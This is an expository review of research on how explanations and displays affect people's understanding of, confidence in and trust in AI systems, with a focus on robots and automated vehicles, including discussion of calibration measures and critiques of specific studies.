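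A test without human participants suggests that some saliency maps contain little information about errors. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, calculated how strongly each map was concentrated on the relevant part of the chest. Combining this number with the classifier's confidence improved error detection by at most 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This does not prove that maps are useless to people, because a radiologist might notice other things in them.

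### Finding out why a robot failed

People who live or work with a robot may have to help it after it fails. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested which explanations help non-experts identify the cause of a failure and choose a remedy. Their simulated robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a kitchen table to the counter. It could fail for six reasons, including that the object was hidden from its view, too far away or not there.

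All participants first diagnosed six failures without help. They then diagnosed twelve more, with an explanation that depended on their group. For a hidden object, the explanations were roughly as follows:

| Group | Explanation |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Action | The robot could not find the object |
| Action and reason | The robot could not find the object because it is hidden from view |
| Action and history | The robot finished scanning the objects but could not find the one it wanted |
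| Action, reason and history | The robot finished scanning the objects but could not find the one it wanted because it is hidden from view |

The score was the improvement from the first set of failures to the second, and the group without explanations showed how much people improved through practice alone. The researchers excluded 10 of the 80 recruits because they had diagnosed every failure in the first set correctly and were assumed not to be novices.

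Explanations that gave a reason, with or without the history, helped people identify causes better than no explanation (p = 0.001) or explanations that gave no reason (p = 0.014). The fullest explanation was especially useful for faults that left no visible sign in the kitchen. This makes sense because someone looking at pictures of the room may see the milk carton but cannot tell that the robot has not detected it.

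But an explanation that includes "because it is hidden from view" contains the answer to the question about the cause, so it is not surprising that people did better with it. Choosing a remedy was a stricter test because the explanation did not name one. People who received a reason also improved more at choosing a remedy than people who received no explanation (p = 0.007), although the evidence that the reason itself made the difference was weaker. Neither question shows whether participants could later diagnose a new failure without an explanation.

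Das and colleagues then trained a neural network to write the fullest kind of explanation from the robot's internal data. In an office it had not seen during training, about 82% of its explanations were correct, averaged over ten versions of the network. With the best version, 41 new participants identified causes better than with no explanation (p < 0.001) and about as well as with explanations written by hand.

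The researchers conclude that the generated explanations are just as effective, but that is hard to establish with 12 to 15 people in each group. They had also chosen the best version by its performance on the same office failures that they then used in the experiment, so a typical version would do worse. Some versions said that a hidden object was too far away, which might lead a helper to move the robot closer when she needed to clear its view.

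### Right predictions from wrong ideas

Someone can predict a machine's behaviour well while misunderstanding its sensors. Suppose a driver thinks her car judges distances with a camera, when it uses radar. On a clear day, she would expect the car to brake for a stationary lorry with either sensor, so she might answer any number of questions about such scenes correctly without revealing her mistake. In thick fog, she would expect the car to miss the lorry, but the radar might well detect it.

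After months of driving, she may know that the car slows down before bends without having wondered whether it uses a camera or a stored map. That is enough to predict what the car will do until roadworks move the bend. To test what she knows about the car's perception, researchers need scenes in which different ideas about its sensors lead to different predictions.

The instructions people receive also affect what their predictions show. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) describes asking people to follow a model's explanation where it was relevant and otherwise use their own knowledge. These instructions are realistic, but a correct prediction could come from either source. A group without explanations shows how accurately people predict on average from general knowledge alone, but not which source a particular person used.

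Testing people is expensive, so some researchers use a language model to make the predictions instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such a model can make predictions without using the explanation. A high score would then show little about whether the explanation would help a person.

A person can also understand what the system perceives and still predict its behavior incorrectly. At 1.2 seconds before the Tempe crash, an operator who knew that the scene model had a bicycle in the car's lane would reasonably have expected immediate braking. The one-second delay would have made her prediction wrong even though she understood what the car had detected. Asking both "What has the car registered?" and "What will it do?" would separate knowledge of what the car detects from knowledge of how it responds.

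Asking people for their reasons can also help, but it can't replace asking for predictions. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw saliency maps named more of the features that the maps could highlight, but still failed to predict most of the network's errors.

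## How false confidence arises and how it is measured

A wrong idea about what a car has registered does less harm if the person who has it is unsure. An operator who thinks the car has probably registered a cyclist may keep her foot near the brake, but one who is certain has no reason to. Tests that only count correct answers give both the same mark, so researchers also need to ask people how sure they are.

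### False confidence and overtrust

False confidence is being surer of one's understanding of a machine than one's answers about it justify. It differs from overtrust, which is relying on a machine more than its abilities warrant, and people can have either without the other. A passenger who admits she has no idea how the car detects pedestrians, but reads a book because she assumes it will detect them, may overtrust the car without any false confidence. A driver who is certain that the car has missed a cyclist, when it has detected him, has false confidence but trusts the car too little.

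Many experiments measure only trust. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites one study in which people overestimated the accuracy of language models that explained their answers, and another in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Both findings are about overtrust, as is the finding of the 216-person vehicle experiment described in the next section. None of these findings shows whether people also overestimated how well they understood the machine.

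### Bias and calibration

The simplest measure of false confidence is the bias score:

Bias = mean confidence − proportion of answers that are correct

If an operator is 90% sure of her answers on average and gets 70% right, her bias is +0.20, so she is overconfident. A negative bias means underconfidence.

A bias of zero can hide a serious problem. Suppose two operators each answer 20 questions about a car's scene model. Each says they are 60% sure of ten answers and 100% sure of the other ten, and each gets 16 right.

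| Operator | Right when 60% sure | Right when 100% sure | Bias | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Second | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0 |

The first operator is wrong twice when she is certain, but she is also too doubtful about her other answers, and the two errors cancel out in the average. The calibration score detects them by treating each level of confidence separately:

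Calibration score = the sum, over all levels, of (n ÷ N) × (c − a)²

Here n is the number of answers at one level of confidence, N is the total number of answers, c is the stated confidence and a is the proportion correct at that level. For the first operator, this gives (10 ÷ 20) × (0.6 − 0.8)² + (10 ÷ 20) × (1.0 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Zero is a perfect score. If people can state any percentage, researchers first sort the answers into bins, such as 50–60% and 60–70%.

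The score is reliable only with many answers. Someone who is right 60% of the time when she says 60% will not always get exactly six out of ten, so even a perfectly calibrated person would average about 0.01 on this test. An operator could also say "80%" every time, get 16 of 20 right and score a perfect zero, although her confidence would not show which answers to doubt. Researchers can detect this by comparing people's average confidence in their right and wrong answers. For this operator, both averages are 80%. Another operator might average 85% when she is right and 60% when she is wrong.

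Bias also depends on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the "hard-easy effect", which psychologists had already documented in people. In this effect, overconfidence grows with difficulty because confidence changes less than accuracy does. A test made up of scenes where the machine fails will therefore tend to make people look overconfident.

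### Rating confidence in each answer

*Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA)* (McGuinness, 2004) describes a method in which people judge whether a statement about a situation is true or false, then rate their confidence in that answer from very low to very high. A statement that tests whether people know what a machine perceives could be "The car has registered the cyclist behind the van."

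In a military exercise in 2003, players in five countries answered statements about a fictional crisis every two hours. After two weeks, 45 of them had answered at least 100 each. All five national teams were right about 71% of the time but underconfident, with a bias of −0.26 for one team and about −0.07 for the best-calibrated one.

The score of −0.26 seems to result from how McGuinness converted confidence ratings to numbers. It implies that the team's average confidence was about 0.45, which as a probability would mean that the team expected to do worse than chance. He had told players to mark a guess as "very low", and a guess at a true-or-false statement is right half the time, so "very low" should have counted as 0.5. With that correction, this team would probably be close to well calibrated, and the teams that had looked best would be somewhat overconfident.

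McGuinness also describes an earlier driving study that avoided this problem. Each question had two possible answers, and drivers rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Older drivers were slightly less accurate than younger ones, but distinctly overconfident.

He proposed applying signal detection theory to the confidence ratings as well. Being sure of a right answer counts as a hit, and being sure of a wrong one counts as a false alarm. The result measures how well people can tell their own right answers from their wrong ones, which the bias score does not.

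Edgar, Catherwood and colleagues (2018) developed the technique further in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness (QASA)*. They recommend using at least 20 statements because, with fewer, a handful of answers can greatly change the result.

Their work also shows how a badly worded statement could make people look falsely confident. Among 35 firefighters who had followed a simulated factory fire, only about 10% gave the expected answer to "There was only a small amount of storage," compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The firefighters may have had a different idea of "small" from the officer who wrote the statement, and Edgar and colleagues dropped it. A firefighter who was sure of his answer would have counted as overconfident even if he knew exactly what was in the building.

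### A robot's field of view

*Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (Wang, Phatak and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately people judged what a robot could see and how confident they were in those judgments. The robot was Pepper, the humanoid from the hidden-ball videos. Its horizontal field of view is 54.4 degrees, whereas a person's is over 180.

The 41 participants, aged 18 to 30, were building a model aeroplane and needed four objects from a table in front of the robot Pepper. They had to guess whether Pepper could see each object. If they thought it could, they asked Pepper to hand them the object, and if not, they said they would take it themselves. They never learned whether they had guessed correctly.

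They wore an augmented-reality headset, which adds virtual objects to the wearer's view of the room. It could show four indicators of the robot's field of view:

- Eye Sockets deepened the robot's eye sockets until their edges appeared to limit its view to 54.4 degrees.
- Near-Eye Blocks placed a block on either side of the robot's eyes.
- Extended Blocks ran triangular panels from the sides of the eyes to the table, covering the areas outside the robot's view.
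- Blocks at Task placed blocks on the table itself, with no connection to the robot.

Each participant made one guess with no indicator, one with Eye Sockets and one with Near-Eye Blocks, in varying order. For the fourth and final guess, 21 people had Extended Blocks and 20 had Blocks at Task. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The gap in the table is confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 as (x − 1) ÷ 6, minus accuracy. The confidence of people who guessed right is calculated from the published averages.

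| Indicator | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 5.73 | 0.79 − 0.66 = +0.13 | 5.81 | 5.57 |
| Eye Sockets | 85% | 5.61 | 0.77 − 0.85 = −0.08 | 5.63 | 5.50 |
| Near-Eye Blocks | 71% | 5.32 | 0.72 − 0.71 = +0.01 | 5.34 | 5.25 |
| Extended Blocks | 81% | 6.19 | 0.87 − 0.81 = +0.06 | 6.12 | 6.50 |
| Blocks at Task | 95% | 5.85 | 0.81 − 0.95 = −0.14 | Not reported | Only one person |

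Without an indicator, participants were right 66% of the time, hardly better than if they had assumed that Pepper could see everything. That assumption would have been right about 62% of the time, because two of the four objects were always in its view and a third was in view half the time. With Blocks at Task, participants made only one wrong guess in 20. The differences between the other indicators are less certain, because Wang and colleagues tested each accuracy figure against guessing, not against accuracy without an indicator. The increase to 71% with Near-Eye Blocks amounts to two people.

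Confidence, by contrast, stayed between 5.3 and 6.2. For most comparisons, the researchers calculated that their data were 3.4 to 3.9 times as likely if there were no real difference in confidence as if there were one, which counts as moderate evidence of no difference. The comparison between Extended Blocks and Blocks at Task was inconclusive.

So participants were about as confident when a third of them were wrong as when almost all of them were right. The gap changed from +0.13 with no indicator to −0.14 with Blocks at Task, and almost all of that change came from accuracy. This fits the hard-easy effect, since the blocks made the question easier.

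The exact gaps deserve little weight, because someone who circles 6 out of 7 isn't necessarily claiming to be 83% sure. The wording of the question adds to the doubt. Participants rated how much they agreed that they were confident the robot could see the object. If they had decided to take the object themselves, the researchers reversed the rating, so a 2 became a 6. But a participant might have given a 2 because she was unsure, and the reversal would have recorded her as very confident.

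A small average gap can also hide poor calibration among individuals. Near-Eye Blocks had a gap of almost zero, but the 12 people who guessed wrong were nearly as confident as the 29 who guessed right. Their confidence was therefore almost useless as a sign of whether they were correct, as it was with no indicator and with Eye Sockets.

With Extended Blocks, the four people who guessed wrong were more confident than the 17 who guessed right. Their comments help explain why. The headset could add light but not block it, so the panels looked semi-transparent and the tools behind them stayed visible. Some participants took the panels for two cones of vision coming from the robot's eyes. They concluded that Pepper could see the objects covered by the panels but not the ones between them, which is the reverse of the truth. One thought Pepper could see a tool because "the flare illuminated the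 red screwdriver".

The panels accurately marked the edges of the robot's view, so a more accurate display would not have prevented this mistake. Four people are too few to show that Extended Blocks cause more false confidence than the other designs, but their answers show how a person can misread an accurate display and feel sure of the result. Participants also answered fastest with Extended Blocks, averaging 6.6 seconds, compared with 11.4 for Blocks at Task. Some of the people who saw blocks on the table had to stop and work out how the blocks related to the robot's eyes.

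### The feeling of understanding

People often think they know how a bicycle or a crossbow works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. One suspected cause is that people who can name a system's parts feel they understand how the parts work together. A driver who knows her car has cameras and radar may therefore feel she knows how it detects a cyclist.

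*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for this illusion in people using explanations of software that predicted whether borrowers would miss a loan payment. The explanation was a coloured table of 16 loan requests that showed how much each fact about an applicant raised or lowered the predicted risk compared with the average. For instance, having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. The table was easy to read but did not show how the facts affected one another.

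Forty people took part under supervision by video call, and 107 did so online without supervision. They rated their understanding of the software from 1 to 7 at several points:

| When they gave the rating | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only predictions | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the software worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
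| After predicting its output in eight cases | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how many they got right | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Supervised participants became significantly less sure after writing an explanation. Online participants did not, perhaps because they put less effort into it (they spent 6.7 minutes writing, compared with 10.9 for the supervised group). Ratings fell significantly in both groups when people saw their test results. They had averaged 2.85 and 2.66 correct predictions out of eight, compared with 1.86 for guessing.

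People's ratings fell after they saw their results, which is partly a sensible response to a bad mark. It is more revealing that taking the test had not lowered their ratings at all. They got most of the answers wrong without noticing, much as a driver may not notice that a blind-spot light has missed a cyclist. An interview or test that gives no feedback may therefore leave false confidence intact.

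The study doesn't show that explanations created the illusion. Online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 before they saw any explanations, and no group went through all the stages without them. The explanations raised that rating significantly, but they may also have taught people something. Because the study didn't test understanding beforehand, it can't show whether confidence rose more than understanding did.

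### Explanations without content

A sentence can sound like an explanation without explaining anything. In a well-known 1970s experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the asker gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said it was because she had to make copies.

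*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea with a nutrition app. Thirty people with an IT background used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as a request for details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten read that the app used those details to calculate calories and nutritional values.

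| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they understood how the app processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

(Four of the six people who felt they understood the real explanation agreed strongly, whereas nobody with the empty one did.)

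The feeling of understanding is remarkable because the app was a mock-up with fixed recommendations, and even the "real" explanations described calculations that it never made. But the groups of ten were very small, and the researchers did not test whether the differences were statistically significant. One of the explanations meant to be empty also told people that the recommended meal would give them the best result, and this claim may be why four people chose the salad.

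Other studies suggest that people don't accept every poor explanation. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, gave people plausible but unfaithful explanations of an AI's guesses about which Eurovision songs had won. These people were less likely to follow the AI than people who received no explanation.

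These two studies measured trust, so they don't directly contradict the finding about felt understanding. Their tasks also let people form their own opinions by looking at a photograph or listening to a song, whereas people can't see an algorithm process their data. A passenger can't see that processing either when a car announces that it is "slowing down because the system has detected a hazard". She may feel informed without knowing what the car has detected or where. Eiband and colleagues recommend that future experiments include a group given empty explanations, and Colin and colleagues used unrelated maps in this way. If a real explanation makes people no more confident than an empty one, its content can't be the reason for their confidence.

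### Fluent and detailed explanations

An explanation that is easy to follow can make people overlook what it leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared several kinds of explanation and tested people on both what each one stated and what it left unspecified. People understood the stated information well in the kinds they found easiest, but did badly on what those kinds left unspecified. A car's display of surrounding traffic could have the same effect. A driver who can read the icons at a glance may assume that the road is empty wherever the screen shows nothing.

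Language models can fluently explain almost anything. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers, first without and then with its explanations of earlier answers. Their mean confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their bias rose from −0.06 to +0.21 if the lowest rating counts as 0, or from +0.16 to +0.29 if it counts as 0.5, because a guess would be right half the time. Practice may account for some of the increase, as in Hase and Bansal's two-step test.

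This is the closest recent parallel to the older findings, and it concerns predictions about text. Other work with language models covers only part of the problem. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) added explanations written by a language model to seven kinds of chart that show how an AI reached its output, including saliency maps. People's ratings of their own understanding rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26, with larger gains among those less experienced with such charts. These self-ratings don't show whether people understood the charts better.

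*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found that people became more confident in their own answers after seeing a language model's answers. The increase was especially large when the model also stated how confident it was. A machine's confident tone may therefore affect people even when the machine gives no explanation.

More detail does not always have this effect. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports that people trusted a software agent less when they were given a full explanation of its behaviour than when they were given none. The researchers suspect that the explanations were too long or complex. The study measured trust in the agent, but the result suggests that a detailed explanation is less persuasive if people struggle to read it.

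### When explanations improve calibration

An explanation can reduce overconfidence by making people more accurate, even if it leaves their confidence unchanged. This happened with Blocks at Task, and probably with Eye Sockets. Without an indicator, 14 of 41 people were wrong but fairly confident. With blocks on the table, only one person in 20 was wrong. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites an experiment in which showing people a model's workings improved their measured understanding but had no significant effect on how well they thought they understood it.

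Calibration can also improve while confidence in wrong answers rises. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), judges made decisions with or without narratives written by a language model. Their mean confidence in wrong answers was higher with the fullest version than without it (3.90 compared with 3.46). Their confidence also tracked accuracy better (p = 0.008), because without the narratives they had been less accurate when more confident. The improved link was still very weak. The judges may have been language models, so the result is more useful as a warning against relying on one measure than as evidence about people.

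If people are confidently wrong because they fill in what an explanation leaves out, one remedy is to state the missing part. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes pairing explanations so that one helps prevent misreadings of the other. For the triangular panels, one line of text might be enough: "Pepper cannot see anything behind these panels." Wang and colleagues did not test such a label. They suggest rectangular blocks, which look less like beams of light, or a headset that can hide the objects completely.

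## Displays of detected objects in automated vehicles

An automated car can show what it has detected as icons on a screen, as coloured shapes on the windscreen or in short messages. Researchers often report that such displays raise situation awareness, which can mean that passengers know more about the road, know more about what the car has detected, or only feel better informed. Experiments have mostly measured knowledge of the road or the feeling of being informed.

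### Marking hazards on the windscreen

*Catch My Drift* (Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll, 2018) tested a simulated windscreen display for a car that never needs a human driver. The display outlined possible hazards in yellow and immediate threats in red. Arrows on the road showed traffic approaching a junction, and a bar marked where the car would stop if it braked hard. Panels near the edges showed the speed limit, the right of way and the system's current reliability.

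Thirty-two people each took four rides of about three minutes through a virtual city. They had the display on two rides and only basic speed and route information on the other two. One ride with each version was in clear weather and one was in fog that cut visibility to about 50 metres. The researchers staged sudden events, such as a child running out from behind cover.

They measured awareness with a multiple-choice variant of SAGAT. Most pauses followed staged events rather than coming at random, but a few came when nothing was happening, so participants couldn't assume that a pause always meant a hazard. After each ride, participants also rated how well they had perceived the scene and how well they had understood and could predict the car's behaviour.

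| | Clear, no display | Clear, display | Fog, no display | Fog, display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average test score | 50% | 70% | 39% | 65% |
| Average self-rating (1 to 19) | 10.7 | 13.8 | 8.3 | 13.4 |

The display raised both measures in both kinds of weather (p ≤ 0.002 for each comparison). The test scores are good evidence that an accurate display helps people notice what is happening on the road. But when a question asked people to mark threats, they gained points for real ones and lost none for marking harmless objects. If the display made people more inclined to see objects as threats, that alone would have raised their scores.

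The evidence that the display helped in fog was stronger for people's self-ratings than for their test scores. Fog lowered self-ratings by only 0.4 points with the display, compared with 2.4 without it (p = 0.036). It lowered test scores by about 5 percentage points with the display and 10 without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.416).

Self-ratings were also a poor guide to who knew more. Across all the rides, they correlated moderately with test scores (0.45), probably in part because the display raised both. On the rides with the display, the correlation was not significant. In clear weather, people with the display who rated their perception more highly tended to score slightly lower. Lindemann and colleagues suggest that the display may lead people to overestimate their awareness, or that participants gave the ratings they thought the researchers wanted.

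They consider a purely subjective gain worthwhile in a highly reliable car because it could make nervous passengers more comfortable. That is a fair argument for passengers who will never have to act, but an operator who supervises the car would be falsely confident if the display made them feel informed without informing them.

The published examples of test questions are about the road and the car's actions, such as how many pedestrians were in the scene, why the car had slowed down and what it would do next. The researchers also assumed that the car could handle every situation, so participants had no reason to look for things it had missed. Almost all participants agreed afterwards that the display had helped them understand what the car could perceive, but the test did not measure whether they were right.

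A survey that the researchers ran before building the display suggests how such agreement can arise. After only reading about the idea and seeing drafts, 51 people expected to trust a car with the display more than one without it (p < 0.001). The researchers dropped the least popular feature, which averaged 3.1 out of 7. It would have shown the range of the sensors and the areas the car was observing, and so would have shown more directly than any other proposed feature where the car could not detect anything.

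### Messages with more or less detail

Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, tested written messages on 340 American drivers, whom they recruited online. Everyone watched six simulated drives, each with an unexpected event such as a stop for an emergency vehicle. One group had no explanation. The others saw messages at one of Endsley's three levels, each of which included the levels below it. When a pedestrian was about to cross, for example, the messages contained:

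| Level | Message |
|---|---|
| 1: perception | "Running pedestrian detected" |
| 2: comprehension | The above and "Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street" |
| 3: projection | Both of the above and "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian" |

At each level, one group only read the messages, and another also heard a synthetic voice read them aloud. The researchers split each video in two and asked three factual questions between the parts, so the maximum score was 18.

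People with any level of message scored higher than people with none (p < 0.001). The effect was large, with message level (one of four, including no message) accounting for about a quarter of the variation in scores. But longer messages did not lead to significantly higher scores than the shortest one. Adding the voice raised scores (p = 0.040), but accounted for less than 1% of the variation.

Some of this large gain comes from the choice of questions. In the practice drive, one question was which road user was in front of the car. Someone who has just read that the car has detected a pedestrian can answer a question like that without looking at the road. The result shows that people read and remembered the messages, and a passenger whose view is blocked may have no other way to know about a pedestrian. It is weaker evidence that they understood the scene. Another practice question was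 what had caught the participant's attention, but only one answer counted as correct.

The short message may have worked as well as the long ones because people can guess for themselves what a running pedestrian will do. Avetisyan and colleagues also suspect that the videos, which lasted 30 to 45 seconds, were too short and simple to reveal a difference. Participants had nothing else to do while they watched.

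Trust followed a different pattern from knowledge. Only the level 2 messages raised trust significantly above that of the group without messages (p = 0.011), even though people at all three levels had similar scores. The level 2 messages also raised mental workload. If the researchers had measured only trust, they would have concluded that the level 1 and level 3 messages had no effect.

As with the windscreen display, the test was about the road. The researchers wrote the messages for each scene instead of relying on a perception system that might have missed someone.

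### Which parts of a display people keep

More detail can crowd a screen, so designers need to know what to leave out. Wiegand and colleagues let their 16 participants decide. While the simulated car drove, participants counted people in a video, which kept their attention off the road. After the car had slowed for the deer or stopped at the green light, they saw a drawing of the scene with nine kinds of information and removed everything they didn't need in order to understand what had happened.

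The detected objects and their predicted movements were the most important. Participants were least likely to keep the symbols that showed where information came from, such as the car's own sensors or a message from another vehicle. The researchers think these symbols may have been hard to interpret.

Participants may also have had little use for the source of the car's information once they knew why the car had stopped, though the source would matter more for predicting the next event. In the scene with the green light, the car received data about the emergency vehicle over a network. A passenger who thinks the car heard the siren will expect it to stop for an ambulance that sends no data. Asking people what they need to understand one event can therefore produce a display that explains the event well but gives them little information about the car's perception.

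Participants' situation-awareness scores rose after they saw the drawing (p = 0.0001). This is a factual result, because the researchers scored free descriptions of what had happened. But everyone described the event both before and after seeing the drawing, so some people may have given a fuller answer the second time only because the researchers had asked again.

### Colouring objects by class

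*Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) reports two online studies of segmentation overlays, which colour each object by its class. The studies measured situation awareness with SART, so a higher score means people felt better informed or more attentive.

In the first study, 32 people watched five versions of the same simulated drive, each lasting about 50 seconds. One version had no overlay. The other four used colour to mark either moving objects alone or both moving objects and signposts, on either the windscreen or a tablet in the centre of the dashboard. The average SART score was significantly higher with the full overlay on the windscreen (19.56) than without an overlay (16.25).

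The full overlay on the tablet scored only 16.94, significantly lower than the same overlay on the windscreen, and participants complained that the tablet version was distracting. The researchers had modelled the tablet on the screens of makers such as Tesla and Mercedes, so the result is relevant to cars already on sale. But it is only weak evidence about those cars, because participants saw the tablet inside a video, where it may be harder to read than a real screen.

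Participants in this study also estimated how far away the car could detect objects. The correct answer was 35 metres. Their estimates averaged about 30 metres for moving objects and 35 for static ones, and did not differ significantly between the versions. The overlays evidently did little, if anything, to improve people's idea of the car's range. However, everyone watched all five versions in varying order, so some people already had an idea of the range from an overlay when they reached the version without one. An accurate average can also hide individual estimates that are far too high or too low.

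In the second study, 41 people watched over three and a half minutes of a real drive through the German city of Ulm, with and without the full windscreen overlay. This time, a neural network did the colouring. It made mistakes and the colours flickered, which the researchers left in to show viewers how uncertain the network was. The average SART score rose from 16.61 to 21.02 with the overlay (p = 0.002). Participants rated both their understanding and the attention they had given higher, so part of the increase came from feeling more alert.

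Colley and colleagues hoped that visible mistakes would give people a realistic idea of the car's abilities. One participant wrote that the overlay "made me realize, how bad the recognition still works" and that they had trusted the system too much without it. But average trust was almost the same with the overlay (3.32) as without it (3.31), and people rated the car's recognition of objects significantly higher with it. Seeing many objects in the right colours may have impressed them more than the errors put them off. The study can't show whether their higher opinion was more accurate, because it did not compare their ratings with how often the network was right.

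### Adding predictions and plans

Besides detected objects, a car's display can show what the software expects other road users to do and the path it has planned. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, tested these three layers. They divided 216 Americans into eight groups and showed them all a drive through Ulm. Each group saw a different combination of the layers, and one group saw none.

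Neural networks produced the detection layer and the pedestrian predictions, which appeared as coloured circles above people's heads. The researchers drew the predicted paths of vehicles and the car's own planned path by hand. All the measures were ratings. SART scores did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.51). The paper gives contradictory results on whether the detection layer raised the understanding component of SART, first reporting no effect and then a significant one (p = 0.016).

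The predictions had a clearer effect, and it was mostly negative:

| Rating | Without predictions | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The car recognises all pedestrians perfectly (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| The car recognises all vehicles perfectly (1 to 7) | 5.73 | 5.02 |
| I would have performed better than the car (1 to 7) | 3.75 | 4.28 |
| Mental workload (1 to 20) | 9.89 | 12.40 |

Showing the planned path also lowered trust, from 3.54 to 3.11 out of 5.

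Colley and colleagues interpret these results as a sign of overtrust. People thought more highly of the car when they saw less of how its software worked, and the researchers doubt that this opinion came from real knowledge, because participants reported only a medium interest in automated cars. Interest is a weak indication of knowledge, though, and the ratings are better evidence of overtrust. When shown no predictions, people tended to agree that the car recognised all pedestrians perfectly in every situation, which is more than anyone should believe about a camera-based network in a busy city.

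However, the lower ratings with predictions were not necessarily more accurate. A separate network predicted whether pedestrians would cross, and a wrong prediction is a different fault from failing to detect someone, but participants rated the car's detection lower as well. The researchers suggest a halo effect, in which a bad impression of one ability spreads to others. If so, people came closer to the truth about detection for the wrong reason, and they might also lose trust in a car that detects pedestrians very well but predicts their behavior badly.

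The lack of an effect on SART in 2022 also casts some doubt on the 2021 results. The 2022 study used much the same footage and detection network as the second 2021 study, but in the earlier study each participant rated the drive both with and without the overlay. People who compare two versions can easily guess which one the researchers expect to be better. In 2022, each person rated only one version, and the advantage disappeared. The samples also differed, since the first was mostly German and the second was American and mostly female. Still, a feeling of awareness that depends on comparison with a plain version would be of little use to a passenger, who normally has only one display.

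### Six rides over three days

All of these participants used a display for a few minutes. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025), 50 Americans watched videos of an eight-minute drive every morning and evening for three days, as if they were commuting. The videos again came from Ulm. A newer network coloured the objects, and icons showed what pedestrians were likely to do.

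| Self-rating | Day 1 | Day 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.92 | Significant |
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 0.94 | 1.60 | Significant |
| Predictability of the car (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 4.05 | Significant |
| Situation awareness (SART) | Average not reported | Average not reported | Not significant (p = 0.90) |

People's trust grew even though they did not feel more aware of the situation. They also found the car slightly more predictable, but the study included no prediction task.

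Jansen and colleagues argue that repeated exposure to the network's visible errors can build trust while keeping expectations realistic. Their design can't separate this from simpler explanations. Everyone saw the overlay, so there is no way to tell whether trust would have grown just as much with plain videos. Participants travelled the same route six times without an accident, which may be enough to make anyone more comfortable. (The researchers cite an earlier simulator study in which trust stayed the same over five days.)

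Participants' comments make it less likely that trust grew because errors became rare. Of the 25 people who commented, 10 described incorrect overlays. They mentioned a statue coloured as a person, lights marked as signs and several people at a bus stop whom the network had missed. Some of these comments came from the third evening. Realistic trust would be higher for things the network detected well and lower for things it often missed, but the published ratings don't show whether participants' trust followed this pattern.

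People asked to rank the layers put the detection of vehicles first. Many of those who commented disliked the icons for pedestrians' intentions, which flickered and were often wrong, and some wanted them removed. A manufacturer that followed these preferences would produce a steadier and more pleasant display, but it would hide one of the clearest signs of what the software does poorly. Jansen and colleagues recognise this risk and argue that complaints about confusing errors do not justify leaving the errors out.

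### Showing explanations only at critical moments

People may also want a display less often than designers expect. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) summarises several studies of when to give explanations. In one, *What and When to Explain?*, participants rode on a real road while an experimenter stood in for part of the automated system. They preferred explanations in critical and risky traffic to continuous information about the car's behaviour. Another study found that constant explanations can overload drivers who still have duties. A third found that drivers prefer an explanation just before the car acts to one afterwards.

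These findings concern preference and workload, not what people knew. They support keeping a display quiet on an empty road. But a car that shows explanations only at critical moments has to recognize those moments, and it can't if it has missed the hazard or misjudged the hazard's path. In Tempe, the software did not treat the situation as an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. A display that waited for this signal would have stayed blank during the earlier seconds, when the operator could have used it.

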